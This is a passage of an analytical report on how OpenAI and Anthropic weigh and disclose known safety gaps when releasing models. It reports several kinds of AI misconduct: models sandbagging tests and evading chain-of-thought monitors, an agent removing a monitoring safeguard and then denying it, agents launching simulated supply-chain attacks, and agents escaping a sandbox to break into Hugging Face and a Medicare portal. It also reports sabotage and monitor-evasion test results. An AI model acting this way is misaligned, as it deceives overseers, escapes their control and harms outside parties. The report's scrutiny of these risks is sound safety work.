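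OpenAI then told Astra and Sol to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes but nearly all of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which also had access to the models' actions, caught almost none of either model's deliberate mistakes. In a similar test with coding tasks, that layer caught 2.1% of Astra's deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

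OpenAI's everyday monitoring was therefore poor at catching sandbagging on the knowledge test even before Astra. A specialised monitor could still find the evidence in Sol's reasoning, but mostly couldn't in Astra's.

These tests measure what Astra can do when told to hide something, which may be very different from what it tends to do. In another test, though, Astra revealed less in its reasoning after testers merely mentioned that a monitor would read it. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every violation in that test. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal complicated reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so a harmful plan that takes a lot of thought should still leave traces.

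The gap affects more than sandbagging, because OpenAI uses test scores to decide how strong a model's safeguards must be. Astra scored below the company's highest risk level in biology, for example. There is no evidence that it held back in those tests, but the score is less reassuring if it could have done so unnoticed. If OpenAI kept debt cards of the kind Wallich and Douglas propose, this gap would weaken the evidence on several of them.

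The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that Astra can solve maths problems without writing any reasoning when those problems take people about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that the estimate might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. It had little time for testing and did not check whether Astra evades monitors in practice. It also found that the reasoning summaries OpenAI gives outside users were missing from up to 80% of some long cybersecurity tasks, which would make it harder for anyone outside the company to monitor the model.

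### The gains on the other side

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it behaved better than Sol in most of the company's tests. These are some of the results OpenAI published.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| **Misaligned outcomes in simulated workplaces, without a confirmation policy** | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| **The same, with the confirmation policy that users get by default** | 8.0% | 3.0% |
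| **Attempts to get around a warning or barrier** | 64% | 19% |
| **Attempts to get around an automated reviewer's refusal** | 5% | 0% |
| **Severe flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks** | 73 | 34 |

"Misaligned outcomes" include unauthorised payments and data leaks. Their rate fell from 18.8% to 3.4% for models without the policy on when to ask for approval. With that policy, which users get by default, the rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. That is still a large improvement, and since the test counts what the model did, the result shouldn't depend much on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

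The severe flags are harder to interpret. OpenAI had each model continue, in a simulation, real coding tasks from its own staff, and used a monitor to flag behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one case Astra took a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, although the user had only asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol, but OpenAI identified these cases by judging the chain of thought, and Astra's reveals less.

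To illustrate with invented detection rates, if the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe actions, the 73 flags would imply about 81 actions, of which it missed 8. If it caught only 60% of Astra's, the 34 flags would imply about 57 actions, of which it missed 23. Astra would then have taken fewer severe actions than Sol, but more of them would have gone undetected. Astra would be no better behaved than Sol only if the monitor's detection rate for Astra's severe actions were less than half its rate for Sol's. That seems unlikely in ordinary coding work, where the monitor can also use the actions themselves as evidence, but OpenAI did not publish the rates needed to check.

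Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed signs of such recognition in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI removed the tasks where either model showed these signs and still found about 57% fewer severe flags for Astra than for Sol. This partly addresses the concern, but Astra may have recognised other tests without its reasoning showing it. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, the model mentioned being tested in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it measured to be substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

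OpenAI also compensated by extending misalignment monitoring to all external use in which Astra works with tools. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before the launch, explains that the monitoring system checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues.

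More monitoring should work better against sabotage than against sandbagging. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly sabotage simulated versions of OpenAI's services, and a sensitive monitor with access to everything caught nearly all of the attempts. The production system did less well, sometimes failing to give an attempt the top priority that alerts the security team. More monitoring does reduce the risk, but OpenAI was relying on a kind of protection that its own tests had shown was getting weaker.

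### Simulated attacks on other people's software

In one less reassuring set of outside tests, AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes responded with a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It invented identities to deceive the software's developers, who had nothing to do with the challenge. No real systems were involved, but a real attack of this kind would harm third parties who might never have used Astra.

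According to the system card, Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning identified the messages as automated.

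A change in wording therefore made a thirtyfold difference. Clear limits help a great deal, but people often leave them unstated. OpenAI writes in the card that a well-aligned model should recognise some actions as inappropriate even when nobody has blocked them. Neither figure is an estimate of how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use.

The card gives no result for Sol on this test, so it doesn't show whether Astra did better. In OpenAI's own test of restraint in cybersecurity tasks, Sol attacked an off-limits system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that this test involved only two planted systems and is limited evidence about other tasks.

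AISI also noted that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. The results are less worrying if Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the whole environment is simulated. But AISI said that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before causing real incidents. AISI was running follow-up experiments on the question.

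OpenAI has since revised the card. On 9 September it expanded its warning that a test with no failures doesn't show a model is reliable outside that test, and it removed a chart of how often models reason about being graded. On 22 September it corrected Astra's health benchmark scores, because it had misconfigured the tests, and added results from updated alignment tests. These changes did not reverse the main findings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary from launch day, lists the alignment improvements without the important warning about tests with no failures.

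### Why GPT-6.1 Astra failed

OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex, where it would do harder work with less help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was more deceptive than the earlier model in internal tests.

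The new model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or giving up before a task is finished. But according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it would continue without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools even when that could be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to find the right balance between persistence and restraint. It is useful for an agent to try another route when the first one fails, unless someone blocked the first one on purpose.

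OpenAI treats a model's own good behaviour as its main protection and monitoring as a second layer, which explains much of the difference between the two decisions. Astra behaved better than Sol but was harder to monitor, while GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than Astra. Withholding Astra would also have left users with Sol, which did worse in most of OpenAI's tests, whereas withholding GPT-6.1 Astra left them with the better-behaved model.

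This reasoning is sensible but has a weakness. The second layer is meant to protect against the company being wrong about the first, yet part of the evidence that the first had improved came from monitors.

By the end of September, circumstances had also changed in ways that could each have made OpenAI stricter. OpenAI had just paused training of its most capable models after one of them got around its internet restrictions, and Altman had joined calls for the industry to slow down. Astra was already on sale, so holding back its successor probably cost OpenAI less than holding back Astra would have.

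Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard when it released GPT-6 Astra and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The reports about GPT-6.1 Astra give no failure rates, so it is unclear whether it was worse than Sol, which OpenAI had been willing to sell. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that it would not accept further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it didn't say what the limit was. Anthropic hadn't specified a limit for prompt injection either.

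In the quadrant's terms, Astra's release was clearly deliberate and hard to call reckless. OpenAI measured the gap, delayed parts of the model's development, limited its most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, and published its findings. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI also started with a limited set of organisations. The decision would look more clearly prudent if OpenAI had also committed to a numerical threshold at which it would stop.

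### From research to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from 18 November, describes how the company now controls models. The post and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for models that could cause severe harm, together show roughly how a model reaches the public.

1. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, without live internet access.
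2. A safety review decides whether the model can move to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work. Astra also had to pass alignment tests that could block this step, and only some staff work could use it at first.
3. Another safety review comes before external deployment, when customers get the model. OpenAI checks each time whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and reach.
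4. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a release needs. Senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Under the framework, before a model at the "High" level is released, it needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, so the framework could have blocked it.

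Sandbagging has no such threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists it, along with undermining safeguards, as a research category, which means OpenAI studies it but does not yet consider it ready for formal tracking. The fall in monitorability therefore counted mainly for its effect on other risks, such as the risk that OpenAI would fail to detect or contain an unauthorised cyberattack by the model. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would rewrite the framework, and a threshold for monitorability would be an obvious addition.

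Safety cases are the newest part of the process. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved one. A central system called Control Room checks whether each job has permission to continue and can cut off its output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run did not stop automatically, which left staff confused about whether it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that they shut it down by hand about two and a half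 hours later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Judged by the containment test, OpenAI detected the problem quickly but took too long to stop it. Control Room should remove most of the technical delay, but it won't help if people can't agree on whether to stop a job or if the monitors fail to detect a model's misbehavior.

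### Who can say no?

Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership can refuse a release, but the Safety Advisory Group can only recommend that it do so. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the group. That power could be defended on the grounds that someone senior has to answer for the residual risk, but the same people also answer for revenue and for keeping up with competitors. Removing the override would achieve less than it seems to, because the group itself consists of OpenAI leaders. Requiring leadership to publish its reasons whenever it rejects the group's advice might do as much good.

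The board also has the formal right to reverse leadership's decisions, which OpenAI granted when it introduced the framework, according to CNN's *OpenAI says its board has final say on safety* (2023). In September 2024 the board's Safety and Security Committee gained the power to delay a release until OpenAI had resolved safety concerns, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*. The November post says that decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee, but it does not specify how many of them either body sees.

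The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that the 2025 framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk doesn't increase. OpenAI itself would judge whether that condition was met.

Outside assessors have no veto over OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes their work as evidence that helps inform those decisions. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire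 will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's task is the most relevant to Astra. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke models to do so, that models have not tried to do so during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Astra's results already cast doubt on the last claim, at least for tasks that need little reasoning. An outside group that can examine unreleased models and training data may be able to judge how serious the problem is.

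OpenAI's terms restrict what Apollo can publish, according to Apollo's account, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

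In September Altman had promised assessors the kind of access employees have. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of this, because the projects are brief, the assessors can't read OpenAI's Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. He also notes that none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That would be the most useful check on a release gate. Transluce may come closer to doing this in early 2027, when it and OpenAI plan to run a second assessment that includes how test results affect release decisions.

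### The dispute over less readable models

A release gate also depends on employees being willing to object. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had raised concerns about new model designs that could be more capable but harder to understand. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, gives both sides.

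The researchers worried about models that do more of their thinking internally and write less of it down. A company might choose such a design because the model reasons for longer or performs better. If one gains an advantage this way, the others have a reason to follow, even if all would prefer models they can monitor. Balesni and colleagues therefore proposed in August that companies agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from seeing a model's reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had drafted a similar proposal.

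On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", though he shared the concern about an industry race towards models that nobody can monitor. The system card partly supports him. In it, OpenAI wrote that it was "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not explain why Astra is better at controlling its reasoning, and that it was still investigating the cause. This doesn't explain why Astra can also do so much more without writing any reasoning.

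OpenAI investigated the leak and asked the three researchers to unlock their phones. It says it dismissed them for breaking "clear policies for handling sensitive information", not for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, a private messaging app, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt, who had worked with Korbak on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, denies it. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt. Wang says the company told her the reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI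 to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

The published evidence isn't enough to establish which account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and employees who care about safety can still break confidentiality rules. But the dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI's account is accurate, and Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. With clear written rules on what employees may tell assessors, staff could cooperate safely and OpenAI could show that it had punished a specific breach.

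### Two incidents in October

Early that October, two of OpenAI's agents undermined the company's monitoring during internal work. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI safety researcher, described both incidents publicly, and Business Today reported them.

On 3 October a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was reviewing a Slack channel under instructions not to send any messages. It found possible misbehaviour that called for a security alert but did not send one, because its reasoning treated the alert as a forbidden message. This looks more like a conflict between two rules than an attempt to avoid oversight. OpenAI could reduce the risk by stating that safety alerts are always allowed, or by sending them by a route that ordinary instructions don't affect.

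The incident on 6 October was more serious. While working on a coding task, Astra removed a monitoring safeguard. When someone asked whether it had done so, it replied that it had not. OpenAI classified the incident as highly critical but found no outside parties affected by either incident. It updated Auto-Review, the automated reviewer that its staff must use with Codex, to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring.

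In the tests OpenAI published at launch, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around Auto-Review. One incident doesn't disprove those results, since they covered a specific situation and tests can easily miss a rare failure. The behaviour was very similar to what had kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. In both cases, the model exceeded its authority and then gave a false account of what it had done.

OpenAI is now analysing whether its agents have a wider tendency to avoid oversight. If they do, the case for releasing GPT-6 Astra becomes much weaker, because OpenAI accepted less reliable monitoring on the basis that the model was less likely to misbehave. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to restrict or withdraw a model that customers already use, which is usually harder than postponing a release.

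## What developers publish about known gaps at release

OpenAI published the test results that count against Astra, so people can argue about whether the company should have released it. Anthropic also publishes a system card with each new model, and since February 2026 it has published risk reports in which it assesses its models together and explains why it considers the remaining danger acceptable. A risk report is a bit like a public version of the register that Wallich and Douglas propose, but it covers only catastrophic risks.

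### From a promise to an explanation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Under the previous version, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

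Anthropic now promises to delay a very capable model in two situations. One is when the company is clearly ahead of everyone else and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its competitors can make such an argument and its own precautions fall short of theirs.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report that covers the evidence, safeguards and remaining risk for each threat, and whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must also disclose when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if other companies' models add just as much. This partly addresses the concern that total risk can rise while each developer compares itself only with its rivals.

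The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve each report and decide how it affects development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, are told afterwards. They have to approve the report only if comparisons with rivals are a major factor in the decision to go ahead.

### The case that Opus 4.6 won't sabotage anything

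On 10 February, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic published a similar assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, the *Sabotage Risk Report*. The model, then Anthropic's most capable, had come out shortly before. The old policy required such a report only for models above a certain level of skill at AI research. Anthropic (2026) decided that Opus 4.6 was below that level, but was finding this increasingly hard to establish with confidence and had promised to write the report anyway.

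Sabotage here means a model using its powerful access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model could distort the results of safety research, hide a flaw in important code, or poison the data that Anthropic uses to train its next model. Anthropic describes eight such pathways.

It argues in four steps that the risk is small. Models trained as Anthropic currently trains them are unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently. Tests of Opus 4.6 found no sign of such goals. The model is very unlikely to be good enough at deception to have hidden them. And it couldn't easily carry out an ambitious plan without working through it in its written reasoning, where someone might notice. That last step would be harder to defend for a model like Astra, which can solve much longer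 problems without writing anything down.

Anthropic discloses weaknesses in most of these steps. Opus 4.6 occasionally sent unauthorised emails and sometimes faked the results of tools that had failed. Anthropic checked it with an automated audit that had earlier caught only seven out of ten models with deliberately planted quirks. One of the three missed models was quietly underperforming on research, which is relevant to the sabotage pathways. Anthropic also calls models' ability to recognise tests its biggest challenge.

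In another test, Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one. With a monitor reading its reasoning, the model succeeded 18% of the time, more often than other recent models. Anthropic concludes that a model with this level of skill would be overwhelmingly likely to get caught if it had a real hidden goal.

This is convincing if the model tries often. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting away with five in a row is about 1 in 5,000. But a model that waits for one moment when a single success is enough would have an 18% chance, which is uncomfortably high. Anthropic ran a different test for such rare attacks, but it couldn't get the model to make a proper effort and had no confidence in the results. Its evidence is therefore weakest for a model that waits, and in that case it relies more on its other arguments, including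 the fact that earlier models showed no warning signs in wide use.

### Risks without numbers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, repeated the sabotage assessment in February and added three other threats.

| Threat | Rating in February 2026 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| **A model sabotages an organisation that relies on it** | Very low but not negligible | Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment to low. |
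| **Automated research causes dangerously fast progress** | Very low | An outside reviewer found the argument inadequate. |
| **People with few resources make known types of chemical or biological weapon** | Very low but not negligible | Anthropic decided that the risk in February had been low. |
| **Better-resourced groups make new types** | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Anthropic rewrote the threshold for this threat. |

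Readers can't tell whether "very low" means one chance in a thousand or one in a million. Anthropic has a reasonable excuse for not giving a number, since nobody has the data to estimate such a probability well and a precise figure could mislead people. It could still say what evidence would raise or lower a rating.

Anthropic devotes far less space to the benefits, about four pages of a report that runs to over 100, and spends less than one page weighing the risks against them. It concludes that its work so far passes a "societal cost-benefit test" because that work keeps the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things, such as making safety practices workable and informing the world about AI.

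These benefits come from Anthropic remaining a leading AI company, not from releasing Opus 4.6 with a particular gap. The same argument would support almost any release that kept the company competitive.

### Who sees the full text

Anthropic removes some material from the public versions of its reports to comply with the law, protect trade secrets, prevent misuse or preserve people's privacy. It redacted a whole appendix from the February risk report. Its technical staff can read the unredacted sabotage report, and it promised to show the redacted text to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

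Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published their assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, together with an internal review and one by METR. METR saw all the redacted text, according to the full version, Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025).

Version 3.0 of the policy requires an outside review only when a report meets two conditions. It must cover a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this a very high bar. The report must also be so heavily redacted that a reader can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, its board or the Trust decide whether it is, and an outside researcher who can't follow the argument can't trigger a review. In April Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review, but by mid-August the Trust hadn't used it.

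Outside reviewers can find serious faults in what developers publish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that this section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the survey's sample size and framing, and because people tend to answer such questions inaccurately.

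Mowshowitz was also alarmed that Anthropic had resorted to surveying its employees when its usual tests could no longer rule out the threshold. But he agreed with the decision to release Opus 4.6 and thought other companies' systems were worse. Anthropic may well have been right that the risk was very low, but METR's review is a good reason not to take the rating on trust.

Anthropic has made some corrections itself. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. Three days after publishing it, the company clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

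### A gap that the February report missed

In August Anthropic disclosed a serious gap that was open while it was writing the February report. Its classifiers, automatic filters that stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, did not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on the platforms where contractors test and rate the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

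About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A software setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so the company's reviewers never saw the traffic. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often poorly. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, all but 62 of them from Anthropic's own teams or from people whose job was to attack the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger in practice, but this judgment depends on how well Sonnet 5 spots dangerous conversations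 among 133 million exchanges.

The gap was inadvertent, because Anthropic didn't know the filters were off, but it is hard to call prudent, because someone could have found it by sending a forbidden question through the contractors' platform and checking whether the filter stopped the answer. Anthropic wrote that its February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has since changed its rating for that period from very low to low, and it says it now seems more likely that there are other problems of this kind that it doesn't know about.

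Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic added that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Senior staff disagreed about the change, which is understandable because neither term has a clear definition.

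Unusually, the August report includes a review by one of Anthropic's own models, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to look for anything misrepresented in the draft or left out of it. After 24 minutes it produced a mostly favourable review with three criticisms. One was that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that revealed a lot about how well its models are aligned, when it could have published a less detailed version.

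Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without adding the missing incident. As the review acknowledged, a Claude model is not an independent judge of Claude models. But outsiders now know from the review that something important is missing from the report, and can ask about it.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of risk reports, because Anthropic had revealed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. His overall view was moderately positive, assuming the company wasn't hiding the worst. Anthropic also used its risk report to disclose "Model 2", an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it had no plans to release. A system card would not normally reveal such a model, since Anthropic publishes one only when it releases a model.

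Changes to the policy make the reports harder to compare. In May Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and the new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August Anthropic said its models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

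Anthropic says the new wording tracks the danger better, and it may be right. But a reader who checks only whether a model crossed the threshold would not notice that the threshold had changed. Rehberger thinks companies come to tolerate more risk in this way. By July the policy had reached version 3.4, less than five months after version 3.0.

### A reassuring figure and a worrying one

System cards also cover more everyday dangers. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 gave a harmless answer to 99.7% of single messages about self-harm, but scored 82% in multi-turn conversations. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the multi-turn score matters more. He is probably right, because a person in a crisis is likely to keep talking, and OpenAI had already admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

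Testers can make their conversations as difficult as they like, so the 82% doesn't mean that 18% of real conversations about self-harm go wrong. Some failures are also much worse than others. Still, Anthropic knew about the weakness when it released the model, so the release counts as deliberate in the quadrant.

A company building a counselling service could use the figure to choose another model or to pass long conversations to a trained person, but the people most at risk are unlikely to read a system card. To show that a later model had closed the gap, Anthropic would need to test both models on the same conversations.

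Another gap in Opus 4.6 did carry over to a later model. Anthropic found in testing that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more willing to help with serious crimes when they operated a computer through its screen. In some cases they knowingly gave small amounts of help with making chemical weapons.

Anthropic published that weakness, then released Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a similar one, which it also published. The Decoder's *Anthropics Claude Sonnet 4.6 arrives with smarter search and coding skills* reports that the model completed simple spreadsheet tasks clearly connected to crime when working through a screen, but refused the same tasks otherwise. Anthropic made the model the default for free and Pro users.

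### Old models stay on sale

In August 2026 the news site TechCrunch tested Opus 4.6, which Anthropic was still selling. The model responded to all ten direct requests with explicit content, which Anthropic's policy prohibits. Ten is a small sample, but a model that complied half the time would comply with all ten requests in only about one in a thousand such tests.

Explicit content that an adult requests in private usually does much less harm than Grok's images of real people. But a company might have built a product for teenagers on Opus 4.6, believing the model would refuse such requests.

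Anthropic can't easily retrain an old model without changing the behaviour its customers rely on, but it can filter the model's answers or withdraw the model. Dubach (2026) notes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model was still available on 7 November and would not be retired before 5 February 2027. At its launch price, it cost more than Opus 5.5, the newer model Anthropic now recommends for most work, so many remaining customers are probably staying to avoid rebuilding and retesting their products, not to save money.

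Neither of Anthropic's two kinds of document is well suited to reporting such a flaw. Its risk reports cover every model on public sale, including old ones, but address only catastrophic risks. In the February report, for example, Anthropic discussed Claude Sonnet 4, an older model with weaker protections against misuse for weapons and noticeably weaker skills in biology and chemistry. System cards cover ordinary harms but mainly describe a model at launch.

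Anthropic corrects its system cards. The changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 lists a change to one benchmark score, from 70.7% to 70.6%. A changelog this precise would also be a good place to list safety flaws found between the model's release and its retirement.

### Releases without a report

Some models are released without a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its model card until weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider it a frontier model. GPT-5.4 Pro also had no safety report at launch in 2026.

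Google's reason is weak because calling a model experimental doesn't reduce exposure if the public can already use it, and a developer that knows less about a model has more reason to warn people. OpenAI's reason is better for catastrophic risks, since a model less capable than those already tested is unlikely to create many new ones. It doesn't apply to other gaps, because a less capable model can easily be worse at handling a conversation about suicide.

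A late report can still help people who start using the model afterwards, but outsiders can't use it to object before release. Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 also came too late for that, although Anthropic published the system card sooner and said in it that the report was coming.

### What investors and users can do with it

Anthropic's share prospectus, the document it gives to potential investors, reportedly devotes 94 of its 335 pages (28%) to risk warnings. The length is weak evidence of how dangerous the models are, because a company can get into legal trouble for leaving out an important risk and so has good reason to include every risk its lawyers can identify.

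Investors can respond to a fairly general warning that a company's products could harm people and lead to expensive lawsuits by paying less for the shares or not buying them. Users need to know which model fails, in what situation and how often. A third party may need to know that somebody is using the model, which they can't learn from a prospectus or a system card.

Some of Anthropic's plainest statements about Opus 4.6 are more useful than its risk ratings. Anthropic reported that better instructions could make the model act without permission less often when it wrote code, but not when it operated a computer through the screen. A business can respond by requiring a person to approve the model's actions on screen. It is much harder to see what a business would do differently if the sabotage risk were rated "low" instead of "very low but not negligible".

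Anthropic said it discloses failures like those involving the contractors' platforms partly so that other developers will check for them. The Next Web noted in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

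## Telling affected outsiders after release

System cards and risk reports help only the people who read them, so they are no use to an organisation that doesn't know somebody else's AI agent has been inside its computers. When a developer discovers that a gap has already affected an outsider, it has to tell that outsider directly, while there is still time to act.

Three incidents from the summer of 2026 show how long developers can take to tell affected outsiders. All three occurred during tests, and only one clearly involved a publicly released model. But a model under test that can reach the internet can harm third parties much as a released product can.

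### Three incidents

Over the weekend of 11 July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An expert quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) said the agents had combined several zero-day exploits, attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would be scored.

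Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. By 25 July it was responding to press questions. Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI did, though OpenAI had to supply the explanation. The agents were running in a test, not serving customers, but that doesn't establish whether customers could use the same models elsewhere.

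The Australian case took much longer. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal. Services Australia, which administers the national health insurance scheme, runs the portal. The agent read parts of internal program files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the model was unreleased.

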